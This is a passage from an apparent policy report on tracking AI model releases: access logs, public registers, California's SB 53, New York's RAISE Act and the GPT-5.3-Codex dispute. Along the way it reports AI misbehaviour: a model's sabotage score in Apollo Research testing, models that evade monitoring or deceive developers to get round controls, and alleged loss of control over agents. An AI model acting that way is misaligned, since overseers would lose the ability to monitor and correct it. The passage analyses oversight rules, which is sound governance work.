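For the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI gave the US government details of its early partners but did not publish their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. So a developer can give an outsider a list of early recipients, at least for 20 partners and under pressure. The news reports do not mention the SSC, and it is unclear whether the committee received the same list. Published safety frameworks may not show who should receive such a list. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 25% on how it described its governance structure, because its framework lacked detail on which bodies were involved.

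### Objections

The most obvious worry is that companies would file too many reports. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points to US bank reporting, which in one year produced 28 million reports on customers and 275 investigations by the tax authority, at a compliance cost of $59 billion. That is about 100,000 reports per investigation. If AI companies had to report every customer who did something related to hacking, they could produce a similar excess of reports.

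An access log can be far smaller because it records grants of access, not individual requests. Opening a model to the general public takes one entry under one approval, even if millions of people sign up. Software matches the entries to approvals, and in Corvane's case the committee reads three entries in a quarter. Too many trivial exceptions could ruin this review. If the software flags every misspelt company name, the committee members will soon stop reading and miss the serious exception.

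Customers may also object to appearing in the log. Cato warns that detailed records of which companies use AI for security work would give hackers a list of targets, and that researchers who expect the government to read their questions may stop asking them. Those are good arguments against logging what users type, but an access log doesn't need that information. Names and purposes can be sensitive too, but the committee could see a code in place of a customer's name and ask for the name only when a grant fails to match.

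*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that laboratories publish a register of decisions for every release, and argues that this would give competitors "governance information rather than capability information". That argument is even stronger for a log that stays inside the company. Cato itself accepts customer identification when a laboratory gives a few partners early access to its most capable systems. Evasion is easiest to disguise in such pilots and previews, so a developer that wanted to start small could log only those.

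The objection that staff will write less down is harder to answer. If employees expect lawyers or regulators to read the log, they may describe every purpose as "partner evaluation" and settle the details by phone. They have some reason to worry, since California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). But the state also alleges that the full extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because the company has not been transparent, so keeping thin records does not necessarily protect a company.

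The effect should be small on fields that software fills in, since a server records the model, account and dates regardless of what staff want. It could be large on the stated purpose of the access and on anything that depends on a partner's candour. Developers can reduce it by offering a short list of fixed purposes instead of a blank box, and by keeping opinions and legal advice out of the log. Some people would still get around the log informally, for example by lending a customer an employee's account. The server would record that as internal use, and only an unusual pattern of traffic would reveal it.

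## What would a public register of model releases add?

A release register is a public list of the models a developer has released, with the date of each release and the approval or exemption the developer relied on. It holds less detail than an access log, but far more people can check it, and they don't need the developer's permission. A user can look up the model behind a chat service. A rival that loses a contract to an unfamiliar model has a commercial reason to look, and journalists and researchers can search for gaps across many companies.

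A public register is most useful when senior leaders are involved in the evasion. A chief executive may be able to keep an exception report from the committee, but can't stop an outsider from noticing that a model in use is missing from a public list. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommended combining duties to publish information with independent verification. A register lets outsiders do some of that verification, but only for the parts of an entry that they can observe.

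### What an entry needs

Suppose that Corvane had registered Tern on 2 March, when its committee approved the model for 50 testers:

| Field | Corvane's entry | Public? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Tern 1.0, with a hash of the weights | Yes |
| Outside access | From 2 March | Yes |
| Scale | Up to 50 testers | Yes |
| Products that use it | None | Yes |
| Basis for release | Safety committee's approval of 2 March | Yes |
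| Conditions | Biological-weapons filter on | In summary |
| Person responsible for the entry | A named executive | Yes |
| Recipients | Names of the testers | No |
| Test results and the committee's reasons | Full decision | No |

If the telephone company's chat page names Tern, any of the company's 300,000 subscribers could see in the register that Corvane listed the model for use by 50 people and in no products. The register would not show them that the sales team had switched the filter off.

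A regulator could hold the confidential fields. The EU's database of high-risk AI systems already has a section for police and border-control systems that only authorities can read. Corvane could also publish a hash of the committee's full decision, so that an auditor could later check that nobody had rewritten it.

### Registering the exemptions

If developers had to register only approved releases, outsiders couldn't tell whether a model was missing because someone evaded the veto or because it never needed approval. Registering exemptions too would rule out the second reason, so any model in use but not on the register would need explaining.

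A public register would also make it harder to claim a false exemption. In the GPT-4 Turbo case, a registered exemption would have had a date, a reason and a named author. The general counsel could have read it and objected without waiting for Murati to ask.

The closest legal precedent is in the EU AI Act, which treats AI as high-risk by default in certain fields, such as hiring. A provider can judge its own system exempt, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but must then register the system in the EU database before putting it on the market.

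In November 2025 the European Commission proposed abolishing this duty, arguing that exempt systems pose no significant risk and that registering them "would constitute a disproportionate compliance burden" (quoted in Fernández Hernández, 2025). This argument assumes that providers judge their own systems correctly, and registration helps outsiders check whether they do. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the EU's data protection bodies objected that the change would undermine accountability and public trust. Another law firm, Paul, Weiss, reports that Parliament and the member states' governments then restored the duty.

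They restored it with less content. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deletes from the entry a short summary of why the provider considers the system exempt and the list of member states where the system is available. The provider still names the exemption it claims. The maker of a tool that sorts job applications could therefore enter "narrow procedural task" without explaining publicly why the sorting has no influence on who gets hired.

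This looks like a poor trade. Providers must still write a full assessment, which national authorities can request, so leaving out a short summary saves them little work, while the public loses the part of the entry it could most easily have challenged.

The classification rules behind the exemption will not apply to these systems until 2 December 2027, so nobody will be able to measure how well the register works for some time. The register also covers only AI systems in particular fields of use, so a developer that releases a general-purpose model without its committee's approval does not have to record that there.

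### New York registers companies

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large frontier developers to register with the state. It uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as California's SB 53, but LexBlog notes that the California law does not require registration. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state's Department of Financial Services has told developers to register by 1 January.

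The Act, as set out in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires a developer to file its names, addresses, major owners and three contacts, but not a list of its models. The developer renews the filing every two years, or sooner if a model changes owners or the filed information changes materially. The state publishes a list of the developers that have filed. A company could release ten models between renewals, with or without its committee's approval, and its registration would stay the same.

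The state could probably fix this without a new law, because the Act lets the office that runs the register consider further reporting and publication requirements. The Act also requires a transparency report for each new frontier model that includes its release date, so an outsider could compile a partial list of models from those reports.

The Act's penalty for not registering is $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, or $365,000 for a full year. This is less than 0.1% of the yearly revenue of even the smallest company covered. The million-dollar fines in headlines apply to failures such as not publishing or transmitting a required document, and can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The attorney general might argue that a missing registration is one of those failures. A state spokesperson declined to say how enforcement against unregistered companies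 would work, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. However, the attorney general has created a unit to enforce the Act, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports.

### What happened with clinical trials

Nobody has measured how well a release register for AI models works, but medicine has a similar rule with a long record. Drug companies and researchers used to be able to run a trial and never mention it if they disliked the result. A 2007 US law requires those responsible for most trials of drugs and medical devices beyond the earliest phase to register them on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. They generally have to post the results within a year of collecting the main data.

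For *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) downloaded the whole register and identified the trials with results due. Of these 4,209 trials, 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all by September 2019. Reporting may have improved since.

The law allows fines of up to $10,000, plus up to $10,000 a day if a violation continues for more than 30 days after a notice. But the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fined anyone when the study appeared. It sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than three years after the first of these results were due, and even then it only threatened a fine. A sponsor who had watched the FDA until then would reasonably have put the chance of a penalty near zero, so the size of the fine hardly mattered.

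This method can find missing results only for trials that were registered. Mathieu and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, instead started with 323 published trials and looked for each one in the registers. They found no registration for 89 of them, or 28%. Only 147 had a clear main outcome registered before the trial ended, and in 46 of those (31%) the published outcome differed from the registered one. Where the researchers could judge the effect of the change, it favoured a statistically significant result in 19 of 23 cases.

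A search for evaded vetoes has to run in the same direction as Mathieu's study, from models in use back to the register.

Outsiders will check the register if it is free and searchable, though others may ignore what they find. Goldacre and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked 67 new trials in five leading medical journals against the outcomes the researchers had specified in advance. In 58 of the trials, they found discrepancies serious enough to need a correction letter. They wrote to the journals about all 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

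I would expect large AI developers to file on time more often than the average trial sponsor.

DeVito and colleagues found that sponsors running many trials were far more likely to comply with reporting rules than those running few, and only a handful of companies train frontier models. But filing on time is a routine task, and an entry filed on time can still be dishonest.

Medicine also has journals that enforce registration, which AI lacks. Since 2005, leading journals have refused to publish trials that researchers did not register in advance, so sponsors who want to publish have a reason to register even if the FDA never fines anyone. The nearest equivalent for AI might be cloud platforms that refuse to host unregistered models, but a developer can usually serve a model from its own website. Researchers also describe a published trial in detail, whereas a company that runs a chat service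 may not even name the model.

### Releases that outsiders can't see

An unregistered model is more likely to be noticed if it has many users. Suppose each user has a 1 in 100,000 chance of identifying the model, checking the register and reporting that it is missing. If users act independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 95% with 300,000 users and about 0.05% with 50. A register is therefore a reasonable check on mass releases but almost useless for small private pilots, which only the company's own records are likely to reveal.

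A codename like Sydney can prevent users from checking the register, even for a mass release, because they won't know which model to look up. Developers would have to register the product names a model runs under, including those their partners use, but a partner could still leave one out.

Official testers face much the same limit. New York has set up a research centre to test advanced AI systems independently, but Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, and that the RAISE Act does not remove this limit for unreleased models.

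### When an update becomes a new model

Developers change their models often, so a register needs a rule for which changes require a new entry. If every change requires one, important releases may be hard to find among hundreds of trivial ones. But if only a new product name requires one, a developer can avoid registering a much more capable model by calling it version 1.1. The disputed GPT-4 features were enhancements to an existing model, so a register with one line per model might not have listed them.

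The RAISE Act requires a transparency report for a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model, but leaves each large developer to describe how it decides what is substantial. This is flexible, but it lets a developer avoid a report by deciding that a change is not substantial.

A better rule might have software add a short line to the register whenever the weights change, and require the developer to seek new approval when a change crosses a threshold set in advance. Removing a safeguard or opening the model to a new group of users should also require approval, even if the weights stay the same.

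The threshold has to apply to the total change since the committee last approved the model. Suppose Corvane must seek approval when a model's score on a test of dangerous biological knowledge rises by 5 points. If it compares each update only with the one before, ten updates that add 3 points each will raise the score by 30 without the committee reviewing any of them. If it compares each update with the approved version instead, the second will need approval because the score will have risen by 6 points.

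## What must developers publish about their models, and would it show that a veto was bypassed?

Outsiders would learn from a register that a model exists, but they learn more from safety frameworks and reports, in which a developer describes a model's risks and how it decides whether to release it. California has required these documents since 1 January 2026 under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Within six weeks, a watchdog group used OpenAI's documents to accuse the company of breaking its own safety rules.

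The group could do this because OpenAI had published both the rule and the facts that seemed to show it had broken the rule. Showing from public documents that a company bypassed its safety committee would likewise require a published promise to get the committee's approval and a public sign that the company didn't get it. SB 53 does not guarantee that either will be public.

### What SB 53 requires

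The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers that train, or start to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and other material changes, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. Most duties apply to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

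A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover ten subjects, two of which are directly relevant to vetoes. The developer must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company, and the governance practices that ensure it follows the framework.

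A committee with a veto would satisfy these requirements, but so might a committee that only gives advice, or a chief executive who decides alone. SB 53 doesn't require developers to have a committee or to name whoever makes the decision, but it does require them to comply with the framework they publish.

The other main document is the transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Every frontier developer must give the release date, the intended uses, any general restrictions on use and a few other basic facts. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and any "other steps taken to fulfill the requirements" of the framework. Most developers already publish a safety report called a system card with a new model,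 and a card that contains all this information meets the requirement.

The list does not include the body that approved the release, the date of its decision or the limits it set. If Corvane's framework did not mention its safety committee, the company could publish a complete and accurate report on Tern that also left the committee out.

The report also doesn't have to state how much computing power the developer used. So when a model appears without a report, outsiders can't easily tell whether the developer broke the law or the model fell below the threshold. The California Legislature seems to have foreseen this problem. It told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether outsiders can verify which companies and models the definitions cover.

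Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. The public has no right to see these summaries. They could help show that an executive bypassed a committee's veto over internal use, but they need not mention whether the committee gave its approval. If the executive also skipped the risk assessment, the developer would have no assessment to summarise.

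SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Corvane's press officer may well believe the sales director's claim that the committee approved the telephone company's pilot, but it is less clear that repeating it without checking would be reasonable.

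The ban is probably less useful against lies inside a company. Its wording is not limited to public statements, but it applies to the developer, and a court may doubt that one employee misleading another counts as a statement by the company.

Large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if they fail to publish a required document, fail to report an incident, make a banned statement or break their own framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, but the penalty section does not mention them.

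One evaded release could involve several violations. Suppose Corvane broke its framework, published no report and then lied about it, and a court imposed the maximum penalty for each violation. The penalties would total $3 million, while the contract was worth $2 million. In the simple model of deterrence, they would deter the company only if it thought its chance of paying them was above two in three.

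### Does a pilot count as deployment?

The California Legislature defined "deploy" as making a model above the threshold "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". A single customer is a third party, so a developer can deploy a model without releasing it to the public. Corvane's sales director could not avoid the duty to report by arguing that only one company had received Tern.

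He could instead rely on the definition's exception for access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". The 50 testers whom the committee approved on 2 March fall under this exception, so Corvane owed no transparency report for them. The telephone company almost certainly does not, because it used Tern to answer 300,000 subscribers, and calling that a pilot doesn't change its main purpose. Corvane should have published a report by 20 March.

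The definition is harder to apply when a partner gives ordinary users an unfinished model and sends the results back to the developer, as Microsoft might have said it was doing with GPT-4 in India. The partner may mainly want a better product while the developer mainly wants test data, and it is unclear from the definition whose purpose counts. A court might ask whether the partner paid, whether the users knew they were testing something, and whether anybody analysed the results. No court appears to have ruled on this yet.

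The duty also applies to models, so new customers don't trigger it again. If Corvane had properly released Tern to one small customer in February, with a report, it could have added the telephone company in March without publishing anything more. Switching off the biological-weapons filter might not trigger the duty either, because the filter could be separate software and Tern itself would be unchanged. The developer's own framework describes how it decides whether a model is "substantially modified". An executive who goes beyond an existing approval is therefore much less likely to leave a public record than one who releases a model the committee has never seen.

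### When does skipping the committee break the law?

SB 53 does not mention safety committees, so bypassing one becomes a violation only through the developer's own framework. Corvane would be in breach if all of the following were true:

1. Corvane is a large frontier developer and Tern is a frontier model.
2. Its framework commits it to obtaining the committee's approval for releases of this kind.
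3. The release went ahead without that approval.

Whether the company has made the commitment will usually depend on a few words. Here is how the telephone company's release would look under four possible wordings:

| Corvane's framework | Was the release a breach? |
| --- | --- |
| "No outside use begins until the safety committee has approved it in writing" | Yes |
| "The safety committee approves major releases" | Only if one customer with 300,000 subscribers is "major" |
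| "The safety committee oversees release decisions" | Probably not, since it could oversee the decision afterwards |
| "Management decides, with advice from the safety committee" | No, unless management never asked for advice |

A company can also change the wording of its framework. California's act gives developers 30 days to publish a material change, with a justification. Corvane might drop the approval requirement on 19 March, release Tern the next day and publish the change on 18 April. A court could well hold the company to the old version until it published the new one, but the act doesn't settle this. The change would still eventually be public, and outsiders could compare its date with the release date.

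A company can also face some legal exposure for what it says outside its framework, including in blog posts and interviews. Suppose Corvane's framework doesn't mention committee approval, but its website claims that the committee approves every release. Bypassing the committee would not break the framework, but the website's claim may be a materially misleading statement about how Corvane manages catastrophic risk.

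Transparency reports can also help committee members without relying on any promise. If members see a report for a model that they never reviewed, they know that something has gone wrong. An executive who releases such a model must either publish a report, which the committee may see, or break the law. This is a real obstacle to releasing a model above the threshold without submitting it to the committee at all, provided that the members check the reports.

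### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs code, on 5 February 2026. Its CEO, Sam Altman, wrote on X that it was the company's first model to hit "high" for cybersecurity, Fortune (2026) reported. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's plan for handling dangerous capabilities, a model is rated High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

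OpenAI was more cautious in the safety report it published with the model, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests. In one test, which simulates attacks across a computer network, it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI did not regard passing all three tests as proof of High capability, but it applied the rating as a precaution because it could no longer rule that capability out.

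To keep people from misusing the model, OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations and asked heavy users of risky features to verify their identity. The dispute was about safeguards against misalignment, in which a model itself acts against its developer's wishes, perhaps by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before deployment. The group argued that SB 53 had made the company's commitments legally binding.

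OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work towards a goal for a long time without human direction. It had said the same in a system card note, where it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to make the intended meaning explicit in later versions.

The framework's text partly supports both sides. In its table of safeguards for High hacking ability, OpenAI listed safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" and attached no condition about autonomy, which supports the Midas Project. In the neighbouring column, which describes the risks, OpenAI did mention autonomy, writing that a model with both abilities could get around its monitoring. A separate table lists a misalignment report as a potential response to long-range autonomy, but the listed trigger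 is a High or Critical rating in any tracked category. The Midas Project's stricter reading seems more natural, since readers would normally look for requirements in the column that lists them. OpenAI's reading is not absurd, though, because the risk column explains what the safeguards are for.

OpenAI could not measure autonomy well, which weakens its position. An appendix to the framework accepts the argument that a misaligned model would be safe if it lacked autonomy, and suggests supporting that argument with tests of long-range autonomy. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had no robust tests of this kind and had relied on substitutes. It was monitoring its own staff's use of the model only after the fact, and acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal use.

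The card also contained evidence on misalignment from an outside evaluator, Apollo Research. The model scored 0.88 out of 1 when Apollo instructed it to sabotage other AI systems in a test environment, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo found generally low rates of covert deception, so the result is stronger evidence of the model's ability to sabotage research than of its tendency to do so.

OpenAI told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" on the substitute tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. The company said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of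 the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

The note's timing also raises the legal question of whether it changed the framework. If it only explained what the framework had always meant, OpenAI had nothing to amend. But if the stricter reading was correct, the note did change the framework, and SB 53 requires a developer to publish a materially changed framework and justify the change.

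The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public finding or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed. California has since sued OpenAI, but over the attack on Hugging Face.

The press reported the complaint five days after the release, whereas the public waited between 16 and 27 months to hear about the three alleged evasions of the Deployment Safety Board. The complaint came out sooner largely because OpenAI had published the rating, the disputed interpretation and the limits of its own tests in the system card. OpenAI also disclosed there that people it had hired to attack one of its safeguards had found six complete ways around it.

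Yet nobody could tell from the card whether a safety committee had approved the release. In the card, OpenAI says the Safety Advisory Group found the protections against hacking sufficient, but that group can only make recommendations. OpenAI doesn't mention the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) or the Deployment Safety Board, so the card could have been the same if the company had skipped both.

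### GPT-4.1, before publication was compulsory

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. The company told the news site TechCrunch that the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. Critics could complain that OpenAI was becoming less open, but they had no law to cite, and OpenAI decided for itself what counted as a frontier model.

OpenAI's framework of the same month did little to narrow this down. In it, the company promised to publish test results for "major deployments" and left the Safety Advisory Group to decide in unclear cases whether the framework covered a model.

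If OpenAI released a similar model today, it would have to publish a report if the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the company called it. Falsely claiming that the model was exempt might itself be a violation. Below that threshold, the company could still publish nothing. Outsiders would have to estimate whether the model exceeded the threshold, but the attorney general could demand the figures.

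A missing report is also weak evidence that a company bypassed its safety committee. The SSC could have properly approved GPT-4.1 even though OpenAI published no system card. A company could also publish an excellent system card for a model its committee never reviewed.

### What current frameworks promise

In May 2026, about four months after the dispute began, OpenAI published a separate document for the regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It is OpenAI's official framework for SB 53 and a public summary of the framework the company keeps under the EU's code of practice. The Preparedness Framework stays in use, and OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of the company's approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

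OpenAI does not promise in either document that a committee with a veto must approve each release. The new framework says a model "may be approved" if the remaining risk is acceptable, without saying by whom, and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework. That appendix keeps the arrangement from OpenAI's 2023 plan, in which the Safety Advisory Group recommends, executives decide and the board may reverse their decisions. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes "all final decisions" and can act without the group. The SSC "can review decisions". Neither document mentions the Deployment Safety Board.

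An OpenAI executive who released a model without the SSC's approval would therefore probably not break SB 53 on that ground alone. The release might breach OpenAI's separate agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, which give the committee a right of approval, but their scope is uncertain. An executive who also skipped testing would breach OpenAI's published framework, in which the company promises to test covered models before deployment and to document why the remaining risk is acceptable.

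Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to keeping part of an approval record, the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary. That could help an employee who doubts a claim that the group has cleared a model, but it would not help with a claim about the SSC or the Deployment Safety Board.

OpenAI's more recent statements are no firmer. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) says that a model needs a safety review before it can move from research to internal use, or from there to outside users. This commitment is useful, and if it were false, it might violate the ban on misleading statements. But the decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the SSC, so it is unclear whether either body sees a particular model.

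Google DeepMind came closer to promising that releases would need approval in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework. If a model has reached one of the framework's danger thresholds, the company can release it only after the appropriate corporate governance function judges the safety case adequate. A release without that judgement would break the promise, but outsiders would struggle to prove it because the wording does not specify which body decides.

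As of mid-2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether to release a model. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors. The policy gave the directors no veto, but the duty to inform them would still have made a secret release harder, since directors who heard nothing about a new model would have had grounds to ask why.

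### New York and the European Union

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require much the same documents as California's law, and Illinois has passed a similar law. New York's transparency reports, like California's, should alert committee members to a model they have never reviewed. A company that already meets the Californian rules will probably have little to add about who approved a model. The main difference for someone evading a veto is that New York's fine for repeated violations is higher.

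The EU requires more relevant information, but the public doesn't get all of it. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the code of practice for general-purpose AI give the EU's AI Office a model report when they put a model on the market. The report has to explain why they consider the risks acceptable and how they decided to proceed. If that decision needed a committee's approval, an honest account would have to include the approval, and an official could ask for the document recording it. The code generally requires companies to publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary to deal with the risks.

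The decision described to the EU may also involve a different body. OpenAI provides its most advanced models in the EU through an Irish subsidiary, and the framework makes the subsidiary's board responsible for overseeing risk "for EU purposes". An official who asks whether the responsible board did its job might therefore get a truthful answer that gives no information about the SSC.

Reports can also go out of date. OpenAI says it will decide every six months whether to update the EU reports on its most capable models, and will update them sooner if something materially undermines the case for accepting the risks. If a partner removes a safeguard between these reviews, OpenAI might have a reason to update a report early, but only if somebody tells the people who write the reports.

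### Do published promises make companies more careful, or vaguer?

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends the Californian approach. It argues that companies have most of the expertise, so the state should let them design their own safety practices, make them disclose the evidence and give public bodies the means to check it. Legislators could easily write the wrong rules now, and this approach should produce evidence for better laws later. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute offers some support, because a small group without access to OpenAI's offices found an apparent mismatch between a rule and a release, and OpenAI had to answer it publicly.

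The law punishes a company for breaking its safety commitments but doesn't require those commitments to be strong. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the minimum was to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A lawyer protecting a company under such a law will replace "must approve" with "may review". Critics can point out what is missing, but nobody can sue a company for breaking a commitment it never made. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, for example, faulted the 2025 version for leaving out incident reporting and the attackers that OpenAI's security is supposed to withstand.

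OpenAI's new *Frontier Governance Framework* fits this prediction. The older Preparedness Framework has a table that assigns specific safeguards to each level of danger, and the Midas Project based its February complaint on one line of that table. The new framework describes a similar level of hacking ability but promises only "appropriate" measures that reduce the risk to acceptable levels. A similar complaint would be much harder to make under this wording, especially if OpenAI argued that the older document was voluntary. The dispute may not have caused the change, since OpenAI needed one document for two legal systems and general wording is easier to fit to both. In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), and that version could be more specific.

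The attorney general has some power to act against vague frameworks, because developers can be penalized for failing to publish a "compliant" document. A framework without concrete detail on how the company decides to deploy a model might not qualify. How much detail is enough remains open, and Ziosi and colleagues list this among the choices California faces in implementing the law.

The sceptics currently have the stronger case on vetoes. Published documents have helped outsiders check safeguards and test results, which companies describe at length, but have so far done little to help anyone check approvals, which companies barely describe.

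A small change to the transparency report would help a lot. The rules could require the developer to state, as a good register entry would, who approved the release, when, and for which users and conditions, or else which exemption it relied on. This would be harder for companies that have no committee to approve releases, but they could write that the chief executive decided.

Anyone evading a veto would then have to lie in a public document, where the ban on false statements clearly applies. Lawyers and safety staff would probably read the draft, and committee members could read it too. If Corvane reported that its committee had cleared Tern on 2 March for 300,000 subscribers, the members would remember approving it for only 50 testers.

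## Which incidents must be reported to governments, and what has gone unreported?

Developers publish transparency reports when they release a model. Incident reports cover what goes wrong afterwards and go to a government agency instead of the public. A company that releases a model without its safety committee's approval does not have to report this to California, because SB 53's reporting duty depends mostly on whether somebody has been harmed. An unapproved release may cause no harm for months, if it causes any at all.

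### What California counts as an incident

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

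The first three require harm. The fourth does not, but it covers only deception by a model, so an executive who lies to the safety committee falls outside the definition.

Corvane therefore had nothing to report when its sales director gave Tern to the telephone company with the biological-weapons filter off. Even if a subscriber had then used Tern's answers to make a toxin that injured five people, Corvane would probably still have had nothing to report. Nobody stole the weights, a model that does what its user asks is not out of control, and five injuries are far below the threshold of more than 50 for a catastrophic risk.

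The first kind of incident comes closest to covering evasion. If the director had handed over a copy of Tern's weights and someone had been injured as a result, an official could argue that the access was unauthorised because the committee had never agreed to it. Corvane would reply that its sales director had authorised it, and SB 53 doesn't specify whose permission counts.

### Deadlines and secrecy

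A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

According to the text of the law published by Counsel Stack, the reporting form must include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer could fill in the form completely without mentioning that the model had no approval.

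The 15 days run from discovery, so a company that notices nothing has no deadline to meet. The reporting section does not specify whose knowledge counts as discovery, which matters for evasion because the person responsible knows from the start. Corvane's sales director knew on 20 March who was using Tern, while the compliance officer might not find out until June.

The reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so the public can't request them. OES or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Neither office has to send a copy to the developer's safety committee. Members of the public can submit reports, but OES has to review only the ones from developers.

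From 1 January 2027, OES must also produce a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so officials may have to leave out much of the detail to avoid identifying them. The first report might also cover very few incidents. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but if none of those incidents met the definition, the state's report could accurately omit them all.

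### How the duty became so narrow

California nearly had a broader rule in 2024, when the legislature passed SB 1047, an earlier bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers to report a safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours. An incident would have qualified if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties, in one of several ways, even if no one was hurt. These included a model acting without a user's request, the escape of a model's weights, and the critical failure of "technical or administrative controls".

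A committee's approval is an administrative control, so bypassing the committee could have been reportable under SB 1047 if it raised the risk of critical harm enough.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that a law focused only on the most expensive and largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The following year he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, after legislators softened it to overcome industry opposition. Wiener told KQED in July 2026 that he still thought the law was strong. But by September he thought the governor should have gone with the original draft, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

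The narrower duty was defensible because companies and officials can usually agree on whether someone was injured, but they could argue for months about whether an event had "demonstrably" increased a risk. However, it means the government learns about near misses, which are the most informative failures, only if the company chooses to report them.

### New York and the European Union

New York made a similar change. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in 2025 also covered the failure of administrative controls. The amended Act closely follows California's four kinds of incident but shortens the main deadline to 72 hours.

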